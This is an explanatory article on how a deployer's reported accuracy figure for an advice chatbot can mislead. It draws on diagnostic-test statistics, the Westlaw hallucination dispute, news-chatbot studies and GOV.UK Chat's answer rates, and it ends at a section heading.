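# What a deployer's reported accuracy figure for an advice chatbot measures

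## What is a reported accuracy figure, and why compare it with a medical test?

An advice chatbot answers people's questions in free text on matters they may act on, such as tax, benefits, law or health. The deployer is the organisation that offers the chatbot to users, whether or not it built the underlying language model. Deployers often publish a single number for how well the chatbot works, typically its reported accuracy, which is the share of graded answers that the deployer's graders marked as right. Medical researchers have produced similar numbers for diagnostic tests since the 1940s, and over the following decades physicians and statisticians worked out how such numbers mislead. Much, but not all, of what they learned applies to chatbots.

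In an invented example, a deployer claims that its assistant is 90% accurate. The deployer's staff wrote 250 test questions, and the assistant declined to answer 50 of them. Graders marked 180 of the other 200 answers as right, which gives 90%. The deployer has not lied, but the figure would have been 72% (180 out of 250) if the unanswered questions had been counted. The figure also depends on how strict the graders are. If 20 of the 180 answers gave the general rule correctly but left out an exception that matters to some users, a stricter grader would fail them, and the figure would drop from 90% to 80% (160 out of 200). All of these results also depend on the 250 questions, which may be easier or harder than the ones the public asks.

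Most advice chatbots have two main parts, a large language model and a search program. The model, which is trained on a great deal of text to produce plausible continuations, writes the answer. On its own it relies on its training, which may be out of date or reflect another country's law. Deployers therefore commonly add retrieval, in which the search program finds the best-matching passages in a store of approved documents (a tax authority's guidance pages, say) and passes them to the model with the question and an instruction to answer from them. If the search finds nothing suitable, the system may decline to answer. An answer can therefore be wrong because the search missed the right page, the page itself was wrong, or the model's answer misstated the page or added something to it. Reported accuracy doesn't separate these failures, since graders usually judge only the final text.

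### The two-by-two table

A diagnostic test sorts people into positives and negatives. To find out how good it is, researchers compare its results with a reference standard, meaning whatever they take as the truth about each patient: a biopsy, for instance, or an X-ray picture of the arteries. Two possible results and two possible truths give four groups of people. The physician Alvan Feinstein, in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests* (1975), used an example with 150 people:

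| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Test negative | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Total | 50 | 100 | 150 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 90 of 100, also 90%. Both are calculated down the columns, from people whose condition is already known. A patient who has just received a result needs the figures calculated along the rows. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct (45 of 55, or 82%), and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct (90 of 95, or 95%). Overall accuracy is the sum of the two correct cells divided by the total number of people, which gives 135 of 150, or 90%.

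Feinstein then applied the same test to a different group, with 20 sick people and 200 healthy ones. The test correctly identifies 18 of the sick and 180 of the healthy, so sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy all stay at 90%. But the positive predictive value falls to 18 of 38, or 47%, which means that more than half of the positive results are wrong.

Overall accuracy held steady there only because sensitivity and specificity happened to be equal. In general it is an average of the two, weighted by prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease:

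accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, applied this formula to the exercise electrocardiogram, a heart tracing that doctors take during exertion to detect coronary disease. Of the 350 patients in the original study, 227 had the disease. Sensitivity was about 60%, specificity about 91% and overall accuracy 71%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the test would be about 89% accurate if 5% of patients had the disease, 76% if 50% did and 63% if 90% did. In the 5% group, a doctor who skipped the test and told every patient that they were healthy would be right 95% of the time, which is more accurate than the test.

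The 71% thus depends a good deal on the researchers' decision to study 227 sick people and 123 healthy ones. Grunau and Linn call that prevalence artificial. A chatbot's test set is artificial in the same sense, because whoever assembles it chooses the query mix (the proportions of different kinds of question), which sets the weights in the average.

Sensitivity and specificity are independent of prevalence by definition, since neither formula contains it. But estimates of them can still rise or fall with prevalence, for example when the reference standard makes mistakes, as Lu, Platt and Dendukuri (2025) show through simulations in *Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. Both measures can also change with the kind of patient tested, which epidemiologists call the spectrum effect.

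### Two ways to map a chatbot onto a medical test

The obvious way to make the comparison is to treat the chatbot as the test and the right answer as the reference standard. This works best when the question has a yes-or-no answer. Suppose people ask whether they qualify for an allowance. A "yes" from the chatbot is a positive result, and the right answer is what the law gives on that person's facts. Sensitivity is then the share of eligible people whom the chatbot tells they qualify, and specificity is the share of ineligible people whom it tells they do not. If few of the people who ask are eligible, a chatbot that tells everyone "no" will have high accuracy but be wrong for every eligible person. Feinstein made a related complaint that summary numbers in general hide the kind of error a test makes. When half the sample is sick, a test with 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity has the same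 accuracy as a test with those two values swapped. In the allowance example, a chatbot with the first set of values would mostly err by telling ineligible people they qualify, while one with the second would mostly err by telling eligible people they do not.

Most questions people ask an advice chatbot are "how do I" or "what happens if" questions, which have no positive or negative side. The table's arithmetic mostly doesn't apply to them, but medicine's experience with study design is still useful for examining whom the researchers included, which results they dropped, what they took as the truth, and whether they checked every result against it.

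The other mapping makes the grader the test. A grader, whether a person or an LLM judge (a large language model that does the grading), examines answers much as a radiologist examines films, and the disease to find is a wrong answer. Here the table applies in full, because the grader's verdict really is a pass or a fail. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are in truth right, and a lenient grader goes through them:

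| | Answer really right | Answer really wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Grader fails | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The deployer reports 90%, and the true figure is 80%. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) makes the same point about disease. The frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people are ill, and the paper gives the adjustments needed. In medicine, a "positive" result indicates disease, which would correspond here to a failed answer. But reported accuracy counts passes, so it is simpler to treat a pass as the positive. A grader's sensitivity is then the share of right answers it passes (76 of 80, or 95%), and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails (6 of 20, or 30%). Treating a fail as the positive would swap these two names without changing the arithmetic.

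This second mapping is close to the vocabulary's original use. Feinstein credits the terms sensitivity and specificity to Yerushalmy (1947), a statistician working on tuberculosis control, whose *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* dealt with inconsistent readings of X-rays. Five experts independently read chest films, taken with four different techniques, of some 1,250 people at a Veterans' Administration institution. On the large celluloid film, which everyone regarded as the standard, the number of people judged to show signs of tuberculosis ranged from under 60 to 100, depending on the reader. With each of the other three techniques, one expert missed between 24% and 30% of the cases he had picked out on the standard film, which seemed to show that those techniques were poor. But he had also read the standard film twice, and his first reading missed 22% of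 the cases he called positive on the second. Most of the apparent fault in the techniques was therefore inconsistency in the reader.

Yerushalmy also saw that the only way to decide who was truly positive was to use one of the tests being compared, which he called "a vicious circle". He partly addressed this by pooling the readers' judgments. He counted as positive only the 61 people whom at least three of the five readers had picked out on the standard film. When he applied the same majority rule to the other three techniques, each missed 10% of those people. He warned that this result still assumed the standard film was correct.

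Both mappings are needed, for different arguments. The chatbot is the test in objections about the choice of questions, unanswered questions, what counts as right, and which answers were checked. The grader is the test in estimates of how far grading errors have moved a published figure, and in attempts to correct for those errors.

### Where the comparison is weak

A chatbot's answer is harder to mark right or wrong than a blood test result because it consists of paragraphs rather than a number or a colour. Two tax advisers could each answer the same question correctly with hardly a sentence in common. An answer may also be partly right, or right for most people but wrong for the user who asked. Some questions have no single correct answer because the law is unsettled or the user has left out a fact that the answer depends on.

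Medicine has milder forms of the same problem. Feinstein objected that forcing both the disease and the test result into yes or no was a "gross and often erroneous oversimplification", and he reprinted data that show how much this can affect a test's score. In 1,149 patients, someone had judged fever by touch before a thermometer gave the actual temperature. Of the 37 patients with a high fever (39°C or more), 15 were classified correctly by touch, 19 were judged mildly feverish and 3 were missed. Touch therefore succeeded in 34 of these 37 patients (92%) if the task was to notice any fever, but in only 15 (41%) if the task was to recognise a high fever. The 19 patients judged mildly feverish are comparable to partly right answers, and an evaluator can change the score by 51 percentage points by choosing whether to count them as successes or failures.

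The usual solution in medicine is to stop forcing unclear results into two categories. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, recommend a table with a third row for indeterminate results, and they note that reference standards which separate sick from healthy perfectly are rare. A chatbot evaluator can likewise report partly right answers separately. This doesn't help with questions that have no agreed answer, where the comparison with medical tests is least useful. A deployer can also replace the model or the documents overnight, so an accuracy figure for a chatbot may become outdated much faster than one for a laboratory test.

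### How medicine came to distrust early accuracy figures

In the late 1960s a group in Montreal reported a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a substance that bowel tumours produce. The test was positive in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, and negative in healthy people and in patients with diseases of other organs. LeBel, Deodhar and Brown tried a modified version under double-blind conditions at the Cleveland Clinic and reported the results in *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system* (1972). It detected 46 of 56 such cancers, or 82%. But it was also positive in 14 of 18 patients with one form of inflammatory bowel disease, in 6 of 8 with another and in 8 of 12 with diverticulitis, and tissue examination showed no cancer in any of these patients. Doctors would want help telling inflammation from a tumour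 in exactly these patients. LeBel and colleagues concluded that false positives seriously limited the test as a diagnostic tool.

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) used CEA as one of two cautionary examples in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, which examined why so many tests had proved worthless after initial optimism. They identified two main causes. Researchers had compared too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which left out the cases that are hard to tell apart. Researchers had also failed to keep the reading of the test separate from the decision about the true diagnosis, so knowledge of one could influence the other.

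Later researchers measured how much such faults matter. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review by Lijmer and others of 184 accuracy studies, which found that designs that recruited known patients and healthy controls separately overestimated performance threefold compared with designs that tested everyone in a single group. The threefold difference is in the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. For example, a test with sensitivity and specificity both at 90% has about three times the diagnostic odds ratio of a test with both at 84%. For a deployer, that would mean reporting 10 errors per hundred when the true figure was 16. The gap can be larger in individual cases. When researchers enrolled patients consecutively to test whether emergency clinicians could find leg clots by ultrasound, sensitivity was 70%. Pavlou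 and colleagues contrast this with studies that did not enrol consecutively and reported 100%, and suggest that those studies may have left out the difficult patients. Findings like these prompted the checklists that now set out what accuracy studies should report.

Begg and McNeil (1988) listed five sources of bias in assessing new imaging tests. Each has a counterpart among the choices behind a chatbot's accuracy figure. The right-hand column of the table shows how each applies to the hypothetical 90% figure.

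| Choice | Source of bias in imaging studies | What to ask about the 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Test performance varies among patients, hospitals and radiologists | Who wrote the 250 questions, and do they resemble what the public asks? |
| Exclusions | Researchers omit uninterpretable results | Why did the 50 unanswered questions leave the fraction? |
| Standard | No definitive reference test exists | What did the graders take as the right answer, and where did it come from? |
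| Checking | Researchers verify only part of the sample | Did anyone compare all 200 answers with that standard, or only some? |
| Grading | Extraneous factors affect how readers interpret a test | Who or what did the grading, and what did they know at the time? |

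## Which questions does the figure cover?

A reported accuracy figure measures how a chatbot did on one set of questions, so it predicts performance on users' own questions only if they are similar. Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) that a test developed among people at high risk of a disease will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity among people at lower risk. Pavlou and colleagues give an example from magnetic resonance imaging of silicone breast implants. On an odds-ratio scale, the scans were 14 times as accurate in studies of patients with symptoms of a rupture as in studies of patients without symptoms.

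Recruiting sick and healthy people separately can produce a large spectrum effect, because the sick people then tend to be very sick and the healthy ones very healthy. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, tried to measure how much such choices matter. They took 184 studies of 218 tests from published meta-analyses and used regression to compare studies with a given fault to studies of the same test without it. The threefold overestimate for separate recruitment comes from this analysis. They also found that studies that didn't describe the people tested had diagnostic odds ratios 1.4 times as high as those that did.

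The threefold figure is a rough guide at best. A later analysis of 31 meta-analyses, which Pavlou and colleagues also cite, found that studies which did not enrol patients consecutively overestimated performance by 50%. Its estimate for studies comparing severe cases with healthy people was higher, at 4.9 times, but only 5 of its 487 studies had used that design. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, which includes the possibility of no overestimate, and the effect was severe for one of the two tests involved and much smaller for the other. So nobody can correct a chatbot's figure for badly chosen questions by reducing it by a standard amount.

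Chatbot evaluators can easily make the same mistake. Suppose a tax authority's staff write test questions by turning each guidance page into a question. Every question then has an answer in the document store, uses the authority's terms and includes the facts the answer depends on. A member of the public might instead ask about "the money I get from my flat" and not mention living abroad for half the year. The staff's questions leave out the doubtful cases, just as testing only very sick patients and very healthy controls does.

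A score on the staff's questions can still be correct for questions of that kind. Pavlou and colleagues mention a suggestion that "spectrum effect" is a better name than "spectrum bias", because an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. The estimate can be wrong when someone applies it to a different group.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

The influence of the query mix follows from simple arithmetic. Divide the questions into kinds, and let *w* stand for each kind's share of all questions and *a* for the chatbot's accuracy on that kind. Then

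accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where the shares add up to 1. The earlier formula for a diagnostic test's overall accuracy is the same sum with two kinds of patient, the sick and the healthy.

Suppose a benefits chatbot correctly answers 95% of simple questions (such as when a payment is due or which form to use) but only 60% of questions about personal circumstances. If 90% of the questions are simple, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%, or 91.5%. If 60% are simple, its accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60%, or 81%. The share of wrong answers more than doubles, from 8.5% to 19%, although the chatbot is the same. A deployer that tested with the easier mix and served the public with the harder one could report its test result honestly and still overstate the chatbot's accuracy in use by 10.5 percentage points.

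Since the shares add up to 1, overall accuracy always lies between the accuracy on the worst kind of question and the accuracy on the best. This chatbot, for example, can't reach 96% on any mix. So an outsider who knows the accuracy on each kind can check whether a claimed overall figure is possible, even without knowing the mix.

The formula also works when a test set has a different mix from real use, if the evaluator knows the real mix. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, demonstrated the medical equivalent with 1,295 patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in the leg. Of these, 289 had a clot and 1,006 did not. The researchers repeatedly drew samples containing all 289 patients with a clot and an equal number without. In a typical sample, a blood test was positive in 271 patients with a clot and 178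 without, so a positive result would be correct 60% of the time. But each sampled patient without a clot represented about 3.48 such patients in the full group (1,006 ÷ 289). Multiplying the 178 by 3.48 lowers the figure to 30%, the same as in the full group. Researchers who take their cases and controls from routine hospital records often can't make this correction, because they don't know how many patients the sample represents.

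A deployer that keeps a log of users' questions can test as many difficult questions as it needs for a precise estimate, then weight the results to match the proportion of difficult questions in the log.

The choice of weights matters in real evaluations too. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC News stories published the same day. The questions came in equal numbers from six of the BBC's regional services, and average accuracy was 88.1%. Accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% on five of the services, but 79.3% on the Hindi service. The 88.1% is therefore the right average for an audience split equally among the six services, but nearly nine points too high for people who read only the Hindi service.

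Even the Hindi figure combines topics of different difficulty. BBC Hindi runs more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and the chatbots did worse on those topics everywhere. When Suzgun and colleagues compared stories on the same topic, the gap between Hindi and the other services narrowed but did not close. Reweighting assumes that the test questions in each category are about as hard as the real ones, and a broad category such as "Hindi" or "personal circumstances" doesn't guarantee this. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* reports that some medical researchers regard the accuracy of tests as "unpredictable" because it may depend on too many factors. That seems too pessimistic for a deployer with a full log, which can keep dividing its categories until the questions within each are reasonably alike.

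### The dispute over Westlaw's 90%

In 2024 there was a public argument about query mix over AI-Assisted Research, a chatbot for lawyers in Thomson Reuters' legal research service, Westlaw. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested it on 202 legal queries and judged 42% of its answers accurate, 33% hallucinated and 25% incomplete. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied in a company post that Thomson Reuters' own testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, a trade press article, called the two findings "radically far apart" and suggested that perhaps only users could find out which was right.

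Thomson Reuters three times refused the researchers access to its Westlaw chatbot, AI-Assisted Research, so they first tested Ask Practical Law AI, a more limited product from the same company, along with Lexis+ AI from its rival LexisNexis and the general-purpose model GPT-4. Thomson Reuters gave them access to AI-Assisted Research after those results came out, and they ran their queries on it between May 23 and 27, 2024.

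Magesh and colleagues used four categories of query:

- General legal research (80 queries) included bar exam questions with the answer options removed, requests to state a well-known rule, and questions about how one Supreme Court case had treated another.
- Jurisdiction or time-specific queries (70) dealt with points on which federal appeal courts disagree, recent changes in the law and the local rules of particular courts.
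- False premise queries (22) contained a mistake about the law. One asked for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.
- Factual recall queries (30) asked for the year, the author or the formal citation of a given case.

The researchers registered the queries publicly in March 2024, before running them (with one exception), so they could not pick out the questions that had made the products fail. They reworded a few afterwards, but leaving those out lowers Westlaw's hallucination rate only from 33% to 31%.

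Any false statement, even one immaterial to the question, made an answer incorrect, but an answer that left out relevant information without making an error counted as correct. Graders then checked the sources cited in the correct answers. An answer was accurate if it was correct and valid sources supported its key statements. It was hallucinated if it was incorrect or cited a source that did not support it. It was incomplete if it gave no source for a key statement, missed the point of the question or declined to answer. For queries with a false premise, a reply that no relevant authority could be found also counted as correct.

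Three people did the grading. To check their consistency, a fourth person graded a random sample of 48 answers from all the products, working only from the written rules and without seeing the first grades. The two sets of grades matched on 85.4% of the sample. Some matches would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

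Kappa is 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.77, which the researchers call substantial. High agreement makes careless grading an unlikely explanation for the gap with the company's figure, though it doesn't prove that the grades were right. Even if graders had wrongly denied an accurate grade to 15 in every 100 Westlaw answers, the corrected score would be 57%.

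Dahn of Thomson Reuters offered a different explanation, suggesting that the study found more errors partly because it "included question types we very rarely or never see". Magesh and colleagues published the number of hallucinated and incomplete answers for every task, so anyone can subtract these from the total to get the number of accurate answers and test this suggestion.

| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Queries | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
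|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | 36 (45%) | 27 | 17 |
| Jurisdiction or time-specific | 70 | 31 (44%) | 29 | 10 |
| False premise | 22 | 16 (73%) | 5 | 1 |
| Factual recall | 30 | 2 (7%) | 5 | 23 |
| All | 202 | 85 (42%) | 66 | 51 |

Dahn did not list the rare types, but false premise and factual recall queries are the obvious candidates. Without them, the score is 67 out of 150, or 45%. The false premise queries had raised Westlaw's score. The factual recall queries had lowered it, mostly because the chatbot failed to give a usable answer. With only those removed, the score is 83 out of 172, or 48%. The objection is therefore right only about factual recall queries, which lowered the score by about six percentage points.

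No other weighting of the four categories would produce 90% either. The highest category score is 73%, for false premise questions, so a mix could reach 73% at most, and only if customers asked nothing else. The researchers also divided the queries into 15 smaller tasks. The chatbot scored above 70% on only one of these, which consisted of two questions about a judge who never existed. For a mix of these tasks to reach 90%, at least two-thirds of customers' queries would have to be about that judge. On the tasks that resemble ordinary legal research, its best score was 60%. Some tasks had only ten queries, so their scores are imprecise, but the scores for the two large categories are more precise. With 80 queries, chance would typically move a score of 45% by no more than about 11 points either way.

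A better objection would be that the company's customers ask easier questions within each category. The study's questions were deliberately challenging, and included disputes from appeal courts and areas of law in flux. On one task in the general category, about how one Supreme Court case had treated another, 2 of 20 answers were accurate. Lawyers may rarely ask a chatbot such questions. The table can't rule out this kind of spectrum effect, but the effect would have to be large enough to cut the share of answers that fell short from 55 in 100 on the study's general questions to 10 in 100 on the customers' questions.

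Grading may also explain a good part of the gap. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to include a false statement. If each answer makes ten statements, and each statement independently has a 95% chance of being true, about 60% of answers will be free of error. Graders who check only the main conclusion will pass many of the other 40%. Thomson Reuters said that two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements, but it did not say what rule they applied or how it treated unanswered questions. That treatment also affects the score. If the study had left out incomplete answers, Westlaw would have scored 85 out of 151, or 56%.

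None of these explanations seems sufficient alone. Easier questions, a more forgiving standard and the exclusion of incomplete answers probably combined to bring the two figures close, but the company published too little to show how much each contributed. Dahn gave the number of test questions only as "hundreds".

The company's strongest point is that it sees what its customers ask, and the researchers did not. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that only the providers know the natural distribution of queries, and that their own rate was not meant as an unbiased estimate for all legal queries. A hard test suited their purpose, which was to find out whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, as some companies' marketing had claimed. The 42% figure therefore does not estimate the share of right answers that Westlaw's customers were getting.

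The mix of queries also affected the study's rankings. GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database, answered 49% of all the queries accurately, compared with 42% for Westlaw. On the 150 queries outside the false premise and factual recall categories, the two were almost level, with 69 accurate answers for GPT-4 and 67 for Westlaw, so Westlaw's maker could fairly object to the overall comparison. Lexis+ AI's lead depended much less on the mix, since it answered 100 of the same 150 queries accurately.

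A deployer's log is an imperfect guide to the right mix of questions, because users learn what a chatbot is good for. Westlaw's chatbot answered only 1 of the 10 queries about local court rules accurately. Lawyers who noticed this would stop asking it such questions, and its accuracy "based on how our customers use it" would rise even though the product hadn't improved. Magesh and colleagues write that the mix also depends on what lawyers have heard about the products' reliability. A new user, who hasn't learned what to avoid, will get lower accuracy than the reported figure.

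The researchers want providers to be more open about the queries they receive. Thomson Reuters called for third parties to evaluate real-world use and proposed a consortium to develop benchmarks. The company could have settled much of the argument by publishing the share of each kind of query in its log and its accuracy on each. Independent graders could then have checked a sample.

### The form of the question

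Two tests of the same facts can give different figures if they ask the questions differently. Evaluators often use multiple-choice questions because a computer can mark them, but people who ask a chatbot for advice don't supply five possible answers. Suzgun and colleagues measured the difference by running one day's questions, in April 2026, both with and without the options. Across 850 pairs of answers from the six chatbots, accuracy was 86.9% with the options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three LLM judges marked the answers. The drop for individual chatbots ranged from 11 to 22 percentage points.

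Blind guessing explains only part of this gap. A chatbot that knew 71% of the answers and guessed at random among five options for the rest would score about 77%, ten points below the actual result. The options presumably also help a chatbot rule out wrong answers or decide what to search for. The three judges nearly always agreed, but no human had checked their marking, so the size of the gap is less certain than it looks. The six chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, so a multiple-choice score may be good enough for choosing between products, but it is a poor estimate of how often a user will get a right answer.

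Test questions also tend to contain more accurate detail than the questions users ask. The BBC questions gave the date and described events precisely, and Suzgun and colleagues expect accuracy to be lower on questions that people phrase for themselves. They also tested four of the chatbots on questions with false premises, which they made by altering a detail in questions about US and Canadian news. For example, one altered question attributed a figure from the Center for Progressive Reform to the Heritage Foundation. The chatbots could choose "insufficient information to answer" as a sixth option. They had scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions, but their scores on the altered ones ranged from 19% (GPT-5) to 70% (Grok 4).

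In the legal study, by contrast, false premise queries were Westlaw's best category, probably because the questions and the marking were different. Many of the legal queries were absurd or asked for a case that held the reverse of the law, and a chatbot could succeed by reporting that it had found nothing. The altered news questions were plausible and differed from the truth in one detail. Two evaluators can therefore both report accuracy on "false premise questions" even though their tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

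For an advice chatbot, plausible mistakes in a question are more worrying, since people often ask for help because they have misunderstood a rule. A small share of such questions can noticeably change the overall figure. Purely as an illustration, if one question in ten had a false premise of the BBC kind, the weighted average would fall from 88% to about 81% for GPT-5 and from 96% to about 93% for Grok 4. Suzgun and colleagues used only 100 altered questions per chatbot, all in English, and describe the results as suggestive rather than as a measure of everyday performance.

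### Reused questions and replaced versions

A test set that represents users well can lose its value if the deployer keeps using it while improving the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot answers 200 of 250 test questions correctly, or 80%. The staff study the 50 failures and correct 30 of them by adding sentences to the instructions and supplying missing documents. On the next run the chatbot scores 230 out of 250, or 92%. Some of the changes may help with other questions too, but if each one fixes only the question that prompted it, the chatbot will still get about 80% of new questions right.

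A reported accuracy figure can be inflated even if nobody looks at the individual failures. Suppose a deployer tests ten versions of a chatbot, each of which would get 85% of all possible questions right. On a test of 250 questions, their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest score will be about 88.5% on average, so a deployer that picks the winner and reports its score will overstate its accuracy by about 3.5 points. The effect will usually be smaller in practice, because versions of the same chatbot tend to fail on the same questions. A similar problem arises in medicine when researchers choose the cut-off above which a blood test counts as positive. Pavlou and colleagues warn that choosing the cut-off after seeing the results can make a test look better than it is, especially in small studies.

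The remedy is to report a score on questions that played no part in development. This is hard for outside evaluators, because they can test a commercial chatbot only by revealing their questions to the company that runs it. Models may also have memorised published questions during training. Magesh and colleagues therefore kept a random half of their dataset unpublished for future tests. They also warn that a company may fix the particular errors in a study without solving the underlying problem. Forty of their queries came word for word from existing collections, and Lexis+ AI accurately answered all 20 from one of these, a public benchmark of well-known legal rules. Those questions may have been used in its training or development, but they were also easy (one asked for the four factors of fair use), so either could explain the perfect score.

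Suzgun and colleagues generated new questions every day from that day's news, so the models could not have seen them in training. Tax and benefits rules change too slowly to supply new questions every day, but a busy advice service receives them daily from the public and can test a finished version of its chatbot on a fresh sample.

An accuracy figure also applies only to the version tested. Magesh and colleagues noticed answers changing during their study, particularly those from Lexis+ AI. LexisNexis released a second generation of that product after the tests, and the researchers state that their results do not cover it if it differs from the version they tested. The data were about a year old when the study appeared in a journal in 2025. The 42% and 90% figures from 2024 are not evidence of how accurate Westlaw's product is now.

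The underlying model's name isn't enough to identify a version. Suzgun and colleagues tie their results to the models and search systems available between February 9 and 22, 2026, and point out that a provider can change the search index or the safety filters without changing the model's name. Such changes could greatly affect accuracy, which fell by 31 to 46 points on the US and Canadian questions when the researchers turned off web search and changed nothing else.

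Old accuracy figures can be too low as well as too high. On an earlier benchmark of news questions, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. The best chatbots in the 2026 study scored about 95%. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but a reader who relied on the 2022 figure would badly underestimate current systems.

Answers that were right when the deployer tested them can also become wrong if the law changes and the chatbot doesn't. Magesh and colleagues included 11 queries on points where a recent court ruling had changed the answer. Westlaw's chatbot answered 4 of them accurately and gave hallucinated answers to 6.

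## What happens to the questions that got no answer?

Some questions never get an answer that a grader could mark. They can drop out in at least six ways:

- The question is out of scope. The British government's GOV.UK Chat, for example, answers only from government guidance, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026).
- A filter blocks the question before it reaches the language model, as happens to very short queries in a Canadian government chatbot.
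- The system refuses because it finds no suitable passage or its confidence is too low. Some users in a GOV.UK Chat pilot got no answer because of how they had phrased their questions.
- The chatbot asks a clarifying question, a feature that the GOV.UK team added after that pilot.
- The answer is only partial. In an example from the Government Digital Service's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, a user asks for the State Pension age, and the chatbot replies that it doesn't have this information but offers guidance on where to look.
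- A technical fault gets in the way. An early version of GOV.UK Chat sometimes failed because the relevant web page was too long, as UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK* describes.

The deployer has to decide how to count each of these. It makes sense to judge a clarifying question by how the conversation ends, counting it as a success if the user replies and gets a right answer, and as unanswered if the user gives up. The pension reply is harder to classify. Treating it as a refusal has no effect on accuracy, but treating it as an answer means someone must decide whether it was right. In the legal study, Magesh and colleagues kept refusals in the total by grading most of them as incomplete.

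Declining is the correct response to an out-of-scope question, so a deployer can reasonably leave such questions out and report separately how well the chatbot recognises them. But the deployer also decides what is in scope. The invented chatbot left 50 of 250 questions unanswered. If the deployer rules afterwards that 30 of those 50 were out of scope, the share of questions answered rises from 80% (200 of 250) to 91% (200 of 220), though the chatbot hasn't changed. Staff can avoid this by classifying the questions before they see any answers.

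### Answer rate and accuracy

The answer rate is the share of in-scope questions to which the chatbot gives an answer at all. Multiplying it by the accuracy among answered questions gives the share of askers who got a right answer, because the number of answered questions cancels out:

(answered ÷ asked) × (right ÷ answered) = right ÷ asked

For the invented chatbot, the share of all questions answered correctly is 80% × 90%, or 72%. This share can't exceed the answer rate. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of in-scope questions, so at most 88% of them can get a right answer. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) treats "relevance and answer rate" and "factual accuracy" as separate criteria.

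A deployer can often raise a chatbot's accuracy by having it answer a smaller share of questions. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The deployer then makes it more cautious, and it declines 200 of the same questions, including 120 that it had answered incorrectly. If its other answers stay the same, it gets 720 of the remaining 800 right, so its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 80% to 90%.

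| | Answers everything | Declines 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 720 |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 80 |
| No answer | 0 | 200 |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 80% | 90% |
| Share of askers who got a right answer | 80% | 72% |

The higher accuracy reflects some useful ability to pick out the questions the chatbot would get wrong. If it had declined 200 questions at random, its accuracy would have stayed at about 80% and only about 640 people would have got a right answer. But 80 people who used to get a right answer now get no answer.

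Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1 unit, no answer 0, and a wrong answer −*k*, the original chatbot is worth 800 − 200*k* and the cautious one 720 − 80*k*. The cautious one is better if *k* is more than two-thirds, meaning that a wrong answer does more than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. Wrong advice on tax penalties or drug doses easily does that much harm, but wrong advice on which form to download may not.

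Getting no answer also harms users, by an amount that depends on what they can do next. If the harm averages a quarter of a unit, because some people wait on a helpline and others abandon a claim, *k* has to exceed about 1.1. But people who get no answer at least know to look elsewhere, which people who get a wrong answer usually don't. UKAuthority reports that some users in the GOV.UK pilot dismissed the risk of inaccuracy because they trusted the GOV.UK brand, which would make wrong answers more harmful.

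A chatbot can also decline too many questions. Suppose it declines another 300, of which it would have got 240 right. Its accuracy rises to 96% (480 of 500), so a deployer that judged it by accuracy alone would prefer this version, but half of all askers now get no answer. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and no answer does neither, the chatbot's total value falls from 640 units to 460.

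### A measured example

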